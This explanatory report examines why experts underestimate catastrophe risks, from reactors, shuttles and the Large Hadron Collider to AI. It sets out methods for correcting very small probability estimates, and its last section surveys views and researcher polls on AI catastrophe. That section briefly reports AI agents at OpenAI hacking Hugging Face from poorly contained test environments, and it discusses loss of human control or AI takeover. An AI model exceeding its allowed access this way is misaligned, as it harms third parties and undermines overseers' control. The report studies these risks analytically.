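A loss of that size is therefore about 600 times as likely with the second set of values. Most of the difference comes from *q*. If *q* rose to 95 per cent while damage still grew by only 5 per cent per level, the chance would be 1 in 78, 100 times the predicted figure. The faster growth in damage accounts for the remaining factor of six.

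The analysts' error, which Sornette and colleagues describe as underestimating the chance of escalation by just 5 per cent, is substantial. If the chance of escalating is 95 per cent instead of 90, the chance of stopping is 5 per cent instead of 10, so the analysts would have had to believe that each barrier was twice as likely to stop an incident as it really was. That mistake is easy to make when few incidents ever test the barriers.

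The model can describe the gap, but this isn't evidence that escalation caused it, because the researchers chose the model's values to fit the two curves. They also warn that the list of incidents, which another researcher compiled partly from newspaper reports, is not reliable enough to guide policy. The list covers many kinds of nuclear facility, while the Reactor Safety Study covered only American power reactors.

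However, there are independent reasons to think that assessments underrate escalation. Sornette and colleagues point out that analysts usually treat a reactor as a closed system in an ideal environment, leaving out neighbouring reactors and spent-fuel pools. They also found that incidents became less frequent after Chernobyl, but the proportion that grew into large losses did not detectably change. With so few incidents, they could easily have missed a moderate improvement, but the result suggests that the industry improved more at preventing incidents than at keeping them from escalating.

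### Experience without feedback

Engineers can sometimes use intuition from a long career to correct a bad model, but whether that intuition can be trusted depends on how they acquired it. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003) reports that the psychologist James Shanteau compared professions and found that experts tended to be well calibrated only if they got consistent and detailed feedback on their errors. Expert bridge players, who analyse the result of every hand, are well calibrated. Blackjack dealers see just as many cards but have no reason to study the results, and they are no better calibrated at blackjack than lay people.

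Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in a 2009 paper that it is reliable only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for some cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. An engineer who maintains pumps works under both conditions, since pumps fail often and in familiar ways.

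Catastrophes meet neither condition. If the chance of a core melt is 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, an engineer who follows a fleet of 100 reactors for 40 years has an 82 per cent chance of never seeing one. If the reactors are four times as dangerous, the chance of never seeing one is still 45 per cent. An engineer who underestimated the risk by a factor of four could therefore retire with the same experience as one who estimated it correctly.

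The feedback engineers do get can be misleading, because a risky decision usually turns out well. Panko cites a ship-simulator study in which skilled watch officers kept coming hazardously close to other vessels and became more confident in their skill each time they avoided a collision. NASA's managers similarly gained confidence from shuttle flights that returned with eroded O-rings. Slovic and colleagues quote an older study which found that people living on flood plains seemed to worry only about losses up to those from the worst flood they had recently experienced.

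People can also misjudge how often common failures happen if they don't find out about them. Panko asked 35 business students to build a spreadsheet, each working alone, and then to estimate the chance that it contained an error. The average estimate was 18 per cent, but 86 per cent of the spreadsheets contained errors. When Panko showed one class the results and asked who thought they were among the few who had got it right, well over half raised their hands. People who build spreadsheets at work seldom test them afterwards, so they can make such mistakes for years without learning how often.

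These comparisons between professions can't prove that feedback improves calibration, because bridge may attract more careful people than dealing blackjack does. But Panko also describes laboratory experiments in which people became less overconfident when researchers told them after each question whether they had been right. General warnings seem to help less. In a second experiment, Panko told some students beforehand how many earlier students had made errors on the same task, and reports only modest success.

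### Who wants a low number

For more than twenty years, people in the American nuclear industry kept returning to the same probability for a serious reactor accident, one in a million. In 1950 the government's reactor safety committee said it would stop worrying if someone could show that a disaster was that unlikely. Experts gave roughly that figure in a 1957 poll, and General Electric calculated it in 1966. By the early 1970s it was the regulators' informal goal for a major accident. In May 1973 Norman Rasmussen, who was leading the Reactor Safety Study but had done little of the fault-tree work, gave it as a rough estimate for a core melt that seriously harmed people's health. These figures did not all refer to the same kind of accident, but if they had come from evidence, we would expect them to change as reactors grew larger and data accumulated.

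People can come to treat a figure they hope for as an estimate without anyone lying. The safety committee needed reassurance about the Hanford reactors, but nobody wanted to shut them down because the government needed their plutonium for the Cold War. An industry group later treated a requirement as a fact about the machine, as the shuttle's managers had. It argued that research into extreme accidents was unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur".

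Organisations also choose which estimates to keep. In the mid-1960s the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, obtained two new estimates of the chance of a major accident. One contractor, working from very limited operating data, could conclude only that an accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. A second estimate, based partly on judgement, put the chance between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 thousand trillion. The regulatory staff judged both useless. The commission published neither, and for years held back a calculation that the worst accident might kill 45,000 people. NASA similarly stopped its risk assessments for Apollo after they gave discouraging results. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency then relied on qualitative methods until the Challenger accident.

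Selecting which estimates to publish can bias the published figures even if every analyst is honest. Suppose the true risk is 1 in 1,000, and three analysts put it at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. If the project's owner sends the first two back for more work and publishes the third, the published figure will be ten times too low, although the analysts' errors were balanced.

It is hard to tell from a wrong estimate whether the person who gave it believed it. But some large errors are sincere, because people make them even when they have nothing to gain. The mechanics had no interest in defending cars, and most of the people whom Slovic and colleagues invited to bet on their own odds were eager to play, although overconfident players stood to lose money. Ordinary overconfidence can therefore be explained without incentives.

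Advocacy becomes a more likely explanation when people with the same evidence give estimates that match their interests. All four companies that supplied American reactors argued that a failed emergency shutdown was not a credible event, while the independent experts put the probability at 1 in 10,000 or higher. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the commission, told superiors that General Electric was using "fake probabilities". This pattern is still ambiguous, because designers may sincerely think better of their machine than outsiders do.

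Concealment is stronger evidence that a low risk estimate was not an honest mistake. Boeing did not tell the FAA about its test pilot's slow response to the 737 MAX's fault, which is difficult to explain as a mistake in estimating probabilities. A series of changes that all lower the estimate can also be evidence. Honest reinterpretations of awkward data should raise a risk estimate about as often as they lower it, so the chance of ten in a row all lowering it is about 1 in 1,000. NASA's changes to its definition of failure for cracked turbine blades fit this pattern, but there were too few of them to prove much.

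However, a motive to underestimate a risk doesn't show that the estimate is too low. The commission's general manager hoped that the Reactor Safety Study would "bury" the alarming report of 1957, and Rasmussen told Congress in 1973 to expect fairly favourable results. But the 1974 draft put the overall accident probability at 1 in 17,000, far higher than anyone in the commission had expected. To calculate it, the team had to consider small pipe breaks, human error and failures with a common cause, which turned out to matter more than the dramatic accidents that regulators had concentrated on.

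The pressure showed more clearly in how the team presented the results. Commissioner James Ramey had pushed for a comparison with everyday risks such as car and air travel, and this became the study's executive summary. According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the Lewis Committee complained that the summary's "soothing tones" did not reflect the uncertainty in the estimates.

### Which way each cause pushes

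These causes usually make estimates too low, but all of them can work in the other direction.

| Cause | Usual effect | When it makes the estimate too high | Does it affect formal calculations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing dangers | Too low | When the dangers on the list get the missing ones' share | Yes, because people decide what to include |
| Assumed independence | Too low when every safeguard must fail | When one failure is enough, as with a line of dikes | Yes, more than hunches |
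| Misjudged escalation | Too low | When analysts ignore what crews can do to stop an accident | Yes |
| Lack of feedback | Too low after quiet years | After a recent or vivid disaster | Partly, through inputs that rest on judgement |
| Incentives | Too low from owners and promoters | From opponents, or officials who fear blame | Yes, through the choice of assumptions and of what to publish |

Formal calculation helps most when feedback is poor, because an analyst can use records of pump and valve failures instead of intuition about meltdowns. It helps less when the analyst has left out a way the system can fail. It can make estimates worse when the analyst wrongly treats failures as independent, since few people would arrive at 1 in 400 trillion without multiplying probabilities.

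Vivid scenarios can make people exaggerate a danger that experts consider remote. Slovic and colleagues describe how, in the 1970s, the public first praised leading geneticists for responsibly warning about hypothetical risks from recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. As the discussion went on, the scarier scenarios got the most publicity, people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and critics vilified the scientists who had raised them. Talking about an unlikely hazard makes it easier to imagine, so people may think it more probable even if they have learned nothing new about it.

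Ignorance can also make experts extremely cautious. In the late 1940s Edward Teller's safety committee proposed that nobody should live within a certain number of miles of a reactor, calculated as 0.01 times the square root of its power in kilowatts. This came to 5 miles for a 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford, where some of the exclusion zones extended beyond the edge of the huge site. The committee said too little was known to recommend anything less. For a modern power reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat, the same formula would give about 17 miles.

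## How should a very small probability be corrected for possible mistakes?

A regulator who receives an estimate of 1 in a billion usually can't tell whether it leaves out a danger or wrongly treats two failures as independent, but can still allow for such mistakes. Three philosophers at Oxford have proposed adding to the estimate the risk that remains if the argument behind it is wrong. Analysts working for NASA have proposed multiplying the estimate by a factor based on how earlier machines performed.

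### Adding the risk of a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability if the calculation is sound. The full probability also has to include the other case:

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

The upright bar means "if the argument is". P(disaster | sound) is the expert's published figure. P(flawed) is the chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and P(sound) is 1 minus that chance. P(disaster | flawed), the risk if the argument does contain such a mistake, is usually the hardest of these to estimate.

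Suppose an expert claims a risk of 1 in a billion. The argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed the risk is 1 in 10,000:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000001

The corrected risk is about 1 in 10 million, which is 100 times the expert's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Other inputs give very different results.

| Published figure | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Corrected risk |
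|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Lowering the published figure from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion makes no practical difference to the corrected probability. The correction hardly changes an ordinary estimate such as 1 in 1,000.

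### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case, and calculations. If an analyst is 99.9 per cent sure of the theory, 99 per cent sure of the model and 99.9 per cent sure of the calculations, the chance of a flaw in at least one of them is about 1.2 per cent.

Good scientists have made all three kinds of mistake. Lord Kelvin calculated from the loss of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from within. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. Los Alamos physicists, who had been right about the atmosphere, predicted that their 1954 Castle Bravo bomb would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and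 the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

To estimate how common such mistakes are, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions of biomedical papers. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In hospitals, where mistakes can be fatal, about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations involved a wrong dose. One study found that 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors.

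These rates are only a rough guide to how often safety reports are wrong. A rounding error rarely reverses a conclusion, and physicists checking whether a machine could destroy the Earth are probably more careful than the average author. But journals retract only papers with serious flaws that somebody has noticed, so the true rate of serious flaws must be higher than the retraction rate. For a long and complicated argument, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw seems low.

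### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN started up in 2008, collides protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. Critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how the physicists' reasons for confidence kept changing. In 1999 they said that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the LHC might, if space has extra dimensions. CERN then relied on the theory that such black holes would evaporate at once, until a pioneer of that theory questioned it in 2004.

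In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered three arguments, each meant to hold even if the earlier ones failed. First, several physical theories imply that small black holes evaporate quickly. Second, cosmic rays, fast particles from space, would already have made similar black holes, and these could have passed harmlessly through the Earth only if they had quickly lost their electric charge. Current physics suggests that black holes that couldn't evaporate couldn't lose their charge quickly either. Third, any black hole that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

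Ord and colleagues praise this structure but say the safety report should not have been the final word. Suppose society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives. With 6.5 billion people at risk, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a serious flaw was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given such a flaw would still have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

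Whether 0.15 per cent is too bold a limit depends on what counts as a flaw. If any serious mistake in the report counts, most flaws would leave two of the three arguments intact. Suppose each of those two independently had a 1 in 20 chance of failing, and the Collider had a 1 in 10 chance of making black holes at all. Then the risk given a flaw would be at most 0.025 per cent, well within the limit. If only the failure of all three arguments counts, the risk given a flaw would be much greater, but such a flaw should be much rarer. An analyst who combines the chance of any mistake with the risk given total failure will exaggerate the overall risk.

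A flaw in a safety case need not mean danger, as an earlier collider near New York shows. Critics had feared that it could create a strange form of matter that would convert the whole planet, and physicists put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety case had relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the alternative. After correcting for this, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year.

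Johnson, a legal scholar, accepts the Oxford argument and agrees that a flawed assessment would not make the Collider dangerous. But Johnson would set the upper limit on the risk at roughly the chance of a flaw, which might be 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. That limit is far too high to be a best guess, because it treats disaster as certain if the argument fails. Johnson warns against confusing an upper limit with an estimate, but thinks it can be sensible to plan for the upper limit when an experiment's benefits are hard to specify.

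The Collider's operation since 2008 without disaster adds little evidence that it is safe, because a black hole might take 300,000 years to consume the Earth, according to Giddings and Mangano's analysis.

### Choosing the risk if the argument fails

When the published figure is 1 in a billion, correcting an overestimate can lower it by at most 1 in a billion, while correcting an underestimate could raise it by far more. This is true even if the two mistakes are equally likely.

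The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), suggests that if an argument turns out to be worthless, people should go back to the probability they gave before they heard it. Suppose a computer model gives a politician a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning an election. If the model has a bug, the chance goes back to around 50 per cent. If Bob has one of a billion lottery tickets, his chance is still about 1 in a billion even if someone has rigged the draw, because there is no reason to think they rigged it for him. An argument that someone is 99 per cent sure of should therefore lower their estimate of a disaster's probability by a factor of at most about 100.

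This also answers the objection that the formula would forbid every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to.

For a machine, the failure record of similar machines is a natural starting point. Feynman's figure of 1 in 50 for mature solid-fuel rockets implies a risk of about 1 in 25 for the shuttle's two boosters. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of the managers' 1 in 100,000, and otherwise relied on that record, would have put the risk at about 1 in 250 per flight. That is still too low, but much closer than the managers' figure to the actual rate of two losses in 135 flights. The Collider had no comparable record, so any estimate of the risk if its safety argument failed was much more of a guess.

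Choosing a number is harder when a theory is probably false but would make disaster likely if it were true. Ćirković (2012) argues in *Small Theories and Large Risks* that such cases are more common than people assume and that there is no simple way to handle them. If a rival theory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right and implies a 50 per cent chance of disaster, it alone contributes a risk of 1 in 2,000. The main theory's tiny figure leaves out this risk because it assumes that the rival is wrong.

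The correction could itself be a mistake. In Ord and colleagues' example, the correction raises a published figure of 1 in a billion to about 1 in a million. They consider a reader who is 90 per cent sure that published figures need no correction. That reader should still raise 1 in a billion to about 1 in 10 million, because 10 per cent of 1 in a million is far larger than the original figure.

### Backup arguments and safe operation

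Engineers who study safety-critical software have reached the same formula. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) consider a regulator who is 99 per cent sure that a new system fails at most once in a billion uses, and certain that it fails at most once in 1,000. The regulator should then conclude only that the risk is below about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher than one in a billion.

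*Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) applies the formula to a newly certified airliner. If 90 per cent of new models crash at most once in 10 million flights, but the other 10 per cent crash once in 100 flights, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000. The numbers are illustrative, and 1 in 100 is much too high for real airliners. At that rate, a fleet of ten aircraft making four flights a day each would have a crash about every two and a half days, far more often than even the 737 MAX crashed.

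The example is more useful for showing the value of a backup argument. Suppose the manufacturer can show that even if the main claim is wrong, the aircraft crashes at most once in 10,000 flights. The passenger's risk then drops from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. Improving the main claim from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion would have barely changed that risk. An engineer who wants to justify a low estimate should therefore spend less time refining the main figure and more time working out what would happen if it were wrong.

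Safe operation helps too. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an engineer who is 99 per cent sure that a system fails at most 5 times in 10,000 uses, and can say nothing about how bad it might otherwise be. In the worst case, it would then fail every time:

0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0105

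That is about 1 in 95. This bound can never be lower than the engineer's 1 per cent doubt, however low the claimed probability of failure. But a system that always fails would fail on its first use, so even a little successful operation rules out the worst possibilities.

| Uses without failure | Highest reasonable risk on the next use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 95 |
| 1 | 1 in 330 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,200 |
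| 50 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

Fifty uses without a failure reduce the estimated risk so much here only because the engineer was already 99 per cent sure. The rule of three, which ignores prior knowledge, would put the upper limit on the chance of failure per use at 6 per cent after the same 50 uses. The uses must also resemble real service, since we would learn little about storms from fifty flights in calm weather.

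### Multiplying by a margin

Benjamin and colleagues tried to estimate how much a new spacecraft's probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) understates its risk. NASA routinely requires reserves for cost, schedule and weight, but had no such rule for accident probabilities. Benjamin's team suspected that the optimism behind budget overruns also affects safety estimates. Adjusted for inflation, the shuttle programme cost about 4.6 times its original estimate.

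Their table gives the extra risk from unknown and underappreciated dangers as a multiple of the calculated risk, so an extra risk of 4 makes the total risk five times the calculated risk.

| Kind of system | Extra risk | Total, as a multiple of calculated risk | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, and the risk has levelled off | 0 | 1 | Four launcher families after 125 flights |
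| New, with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety as the priority | About 1 | 2 | Delta |
| New and under time pressure, but with fewer problems than the shuttle had | About 2 | 3 | Atlas |
| New and complex, with heavy time pressure, and cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 | 5 | Space shuttle |
| New, far beyond past experience, under extreme pressure, and with safety a low priority | Up to 9 | Up to 10 | Soyuz and Molniya |

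The shuttle's factor of five comes from running NASA's late risk model with and without the lessons of the two shuttle accidents. The older launchers had no PRAs, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the ratio from the launchers' failures. For Soyuz and Molniya, they fitted one curve to the steep early fall in failures and another to the slow decline that followed, which they treated as known risk. At the first flight, the curves give failure rates of 72 and 7.3 per cent, a ratio of about 10.

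This is an indirect way to measure mistakes in risk assessments. Some early failures may have come from faults that engineers knew about but had not yet fixed, and a PRA would have included those. Delta's row in the table also doesn't match the analysis, which found that known risks accounted for more or less all of Delta's early failures. That implies an extra risk near zero, but the table allows about 1.

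Four launcher families are also too few to separate the effects of the conditions listed in the table, such as time pressure, management style, priorities and new technology. Other methods of estimating early failure rates gave significantly different answers. Benjamin and colleagues cite as support data on aircraft, electrical and army equipment, in which early risks were up to 6 or 12 times those of mature systems. To estimate the extra risk from these data, they had to assume how much of the improvement came from better technology.

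The margin shrinks as flights expose hidden faults. If the extra risk halves about every 40 flights, as their curves suggest for total risk, a margin of 4 falls to 2 after 40 flights, 1 after 80 and just under 0.5 after 125. The table also requires evidence that the risk has levelled off, because later changes can increase it. NASA lost Columbia on the shuttle's 113th flight, after a change to the foam had made the shuttle more dangerous.

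Crew Dragon's calculated risk was 1 in 276. Adding an extra risk equal to the calculated risk would have raised the total to 1 in 138, and adding four times the calculated risk would have raised it to about 1 in 55. To meet NASA's limit of 1 in 270 with the larger addition, the calculated risk would have had to be below 1 in 1,350.

### When to multiply and when to add

The two corrections give very different results because they allow for different mistakes. Benjamin and colleagues assume that a competent assessment has missed some of the ways a machine can fail, and that the missing risk is roughly proportional to the known risk. Their reason is that repairs often reduce both. After Columbia, for example, astronauts began inspecting the shuttle in orbit for foam damage, which also protected them against damage from space debris. Ord and colleagues' correction sets a minimum for the estimate,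 because it allows for the argument being wrong altogether, in which case its figure is no guide to the true risk.

The table compares a fivefold multiplier with the 1 in 10 million floor from the first example.

| Calculated risk | Multiplied by 5 | With 1 in 10 million added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 910,000 |
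| 1 in a billion | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 10 million |

With these numbers, the multiplier raises the estimate more than the floor does when the calculated risk is above 1 in 40 million, and less when the risk is below that.

The multiplier suits a new spacecraft or reactor that has a thorough PRA and a calculated risk not far from the failure rate of similar machines. Benjamin and colleagues say that their factors don't apply to assessments that knowingly leave out important risks. The factors also can't correct a figure that has no good basis. Multiplying the shuttle managers' 1 in 100,000 by 10 gives 1 in 10,000, which is still more than 100 times too low. Multiplied by 10, Boeing's estimate for the 787 battery, which relied on data from different cells, would still have been 12 to 40 times too low.

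The floor suits claims like 1 in a billion, especially when they depend on one long chain of reasoning or on failures being independent. An analyst can also use both corrections, multiplying the published figure to allow for overlooked dangers and then adding the risk of a fundamental mistake. A long record of nearly identical machines reduces the need for either correction.

### Training, outside review and similar cases

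Warnings and lectures helped only modestly in the experiments described earlier. Regular feedback works better, but engineers can't get it on meltdowns. The flawed-argument formula partly avoids this problem because it requires estimates of larger probabilities. Engineers can practise judging whether an argument has a 1 in 10 or a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, which they can't do with risks of 1 in a billion. Cooke's method could then show whose judgements deserve the most weight.

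Outside review has a mixed record. In the early 1990s, the software that protected Britain's Sizewell B reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A wider review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because engineers could claim higher reliability for a simpler backup system, and later tests confirmed the new figure with high confidence. The review replaced a disputed claim with one that experts could test, although it did not make the software safer. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a similar choice for AI developers, who may find it easier to justify a stated limit on the chance of serious harm than a claim that a system poses no risk.

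Reviewers can also all miss the same error. One of the Collider's magnets exploded during a test in 2007 because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and reviewers had missed it in four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002. If each review had independently caught 90 per cent of such errors, only 1 in 10,000 would have escaped all four. That calculation doesn't hold if reviewers share the designers' training and assumptions, because they then tend to miss the same errors.

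Separate arguments for safety can also share a mistake. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend doing independent calculations with different theories and models, and having a "red team" try to show that the danger is real.

Independent reviewers can be hard to find. All five members of the group that assessed the Collider's safety for CERN worked in CERN's theory division, and about half the world's particle physicists use the laboratory. Johnson suggests that judges who can't follow the physics should look at who made the assessment, what they stood to lose and how simple their argument is. A short argument leaves less room for convenient assumptions. These facts can help a judge decide how likely the argument is to be flawed, but they aren't evidence of how dangerous the experiment would be if the argument were flawed.

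Comparison with similar machines, as with the shuttle's boosters, has the best record of these remedies in the cases covered so far. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini want companies and regulators to record how often approved safety claims have proved wrong, and by how much. Such records would make the flawed-argument formula less of a guess. Strigini's group plans to report on airworthiness directives, the orders regulators issue when they find an unsafe condition in an aircraft they have already approved.

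## Who dismisses AI catastrophe, and how good is their forecasting record?

Some leading computer scientists say that artificial intelligence (AI) will not cause a civilisation-scale disaster. Other people who helped to create the technology put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Nobody can score either group against past AI catastrophes, because there have been none. But researchers have surveyed large numbers of professionals, and many forecasts of AI progress have now come true or failed.

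People use the word "catastrophe" for very different events. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts put the chance of outcomes as small as a $100 billion loss above 10 per cent within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of risk. Surveys of AI researchers usually concern human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* sets a threshold between the two. It defines an AI catastrophe as an event, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's people within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. This is probably the most useful definition, because survivors could tell whether it had happened. However, it leaves out a permanent loss of human control that killed few people, which many researchers also fear.

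### Four kinds of dismissal

Some people accept that AI could cause a catastrophe but give it a tiny probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun's estimate as below 0.01 per cent. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he still isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

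Some forecasters on the institute's panel make the best argument for a low figure. They expect governments to impose protections in response to smaller disasters, before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, a catastrophe would require both a very dangerous AI and a long failure to respond to warnings.

People's estimates of tiny probabilities can also depend on the format they answer in. In a 2023 survey by the institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages, but roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X". A very low figure may therefore reflect little more than a feeling that something won't happen.

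Others dismiss AI catastrophe because they think present methods can't produce an AI capable of it. LeCun argued this in Seoul in October 2026 (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He said that, outside mathematics and software development, current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, and that it doesn't understand the physical world well enough. He also expects AI to improve gradually in many fields, so that no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take control.

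Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley, rejects the argument that AI is dangerous. By his account, Hinton thinks we can reproduce the brain in silicon, make endless copies and combine what they learn until the result is far more intelligent than people. In Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview from October, Jordan says none of these steps is credible and calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term".

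Many researchers share some of these doubts. In a survey of 475 members of the main American AI society, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in every area. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also cites the International AI Safety Report, which concluded that today's systems could not make humanity lose control. But people who worry about AI often accept this and expect later systems to be more capable. LeCun wants new systems that understand their surroundings and predict what will happen next, and his doubts about present methods are no reason to think those systems would be safe.

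LeCun also thinks ordinary engineering can make AI safe. He said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. After AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, LeCun told Forlini that such incidents are "totally preventable". He said the agents did what people had asked, inside test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". Jordan similarly blames "bad engineering practices", and says that chemical engineers would never have allowed explosions just to see how badly things could go wrong.

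This claim is more modest than it sounds because it depends on companies adopting the standards, and LeCun and Jordan both describe a leading company that did not. The comparison with jets is also awkward, because airliners became so safe partly through lessons from crashes. Engineers could learn from small AI accidents in the same way, but not from one that killed everybody, so the comparison depends on LeCun's belief that progress will be gradual enough for small accidents to come first.

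The remaining critics dismiss talk of catastrophe as a distraction from present harms. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers and policymakers should work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". They list disinformation, cybercrime and the use of data without consent among the harms that most concern both researchers and the public. Attention and money are limited, and people know much more about how to reduce these harms than about how to prevent a catastrophe. Jordan thinks the catastrophe debate harms young people and technological development when it dominates. Some critics add that estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. None of these arguments implies that the probability is low, since someone could put it at 5 per cent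 and still think that governments should deal with fraud first.

### What AI researchers say

Four surveys give very different impressions of how common it is to dismiss AI catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey and summarises two earlier ones. O'Donovan and colleagues ran the largest survey, in 2024.

| Survey | People who answered | Question | Result |
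|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers, 2019 | 524 of 2,652 (20%) | Chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | Median 2% |
| Computational linguists, 2022 | 327 of 6,323 (5%) | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war? | 36% agreed, 64% disagreed |
| Authors at leading AI venues, 2023 | 2,778 of about 20,000 (14%) | Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
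| Authors of AI papers, 2024 | 4,260 of 99,516 (4%) | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |

The strongest survey evidence that dismissal is common is that 64 per cent of the linguists disagreed that such a catastrophe was even plausible. But only 5 per cent of the target population took part, and an agree-or-disagree question can't distinguish people who put the chance at 1 per cent from those who put it at one in a million.

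Almost everyone who took part in the 2023 survey estimated the chance that human-level AI, if built, will turn out extremely badly in the long run. The median was again 5 per cent and the mean 9. Among the researchers, 38 per cent gave a chance of 10 per cent or more, 20 per cent gave between 5 and 10, and 42 per cent gave less than 5. Some of that last group were dismissing the danger, but an answer of 3 or 4 per cent is hardly a dismissal. Since 64 per cent gave non-zero chances to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, at most 36 per cent can have put the chance of an extremely bad one at zero.

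*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Another randomly chosen group estimated the chance that humans would fail to control AI *and* that this would lead to extinction or disempowerment. This event can't be more likely than the first, because it is narrower. Yet 51 per cent of this group put its chance at 10 per cent or more, compared with 47 per cent for the broader question. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it suggests that people weren't calculating their estimates very carefully.

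Of the same researchers, 55 per cent said that concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. But 70 per cent wanted society to give more priority to research on making AI safe. Many of them evidently think that the danger is real and that the public worries about it for bad reasons.

The survey may exaggerate the field's concern, because sceptics may have been less likely to answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the same AI society, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but within each group, those who answered may still have been more worried than those who didn't. Even if every researcher who didn't answer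 would have said zero, about 1,000 of the 20,000 would still have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more.

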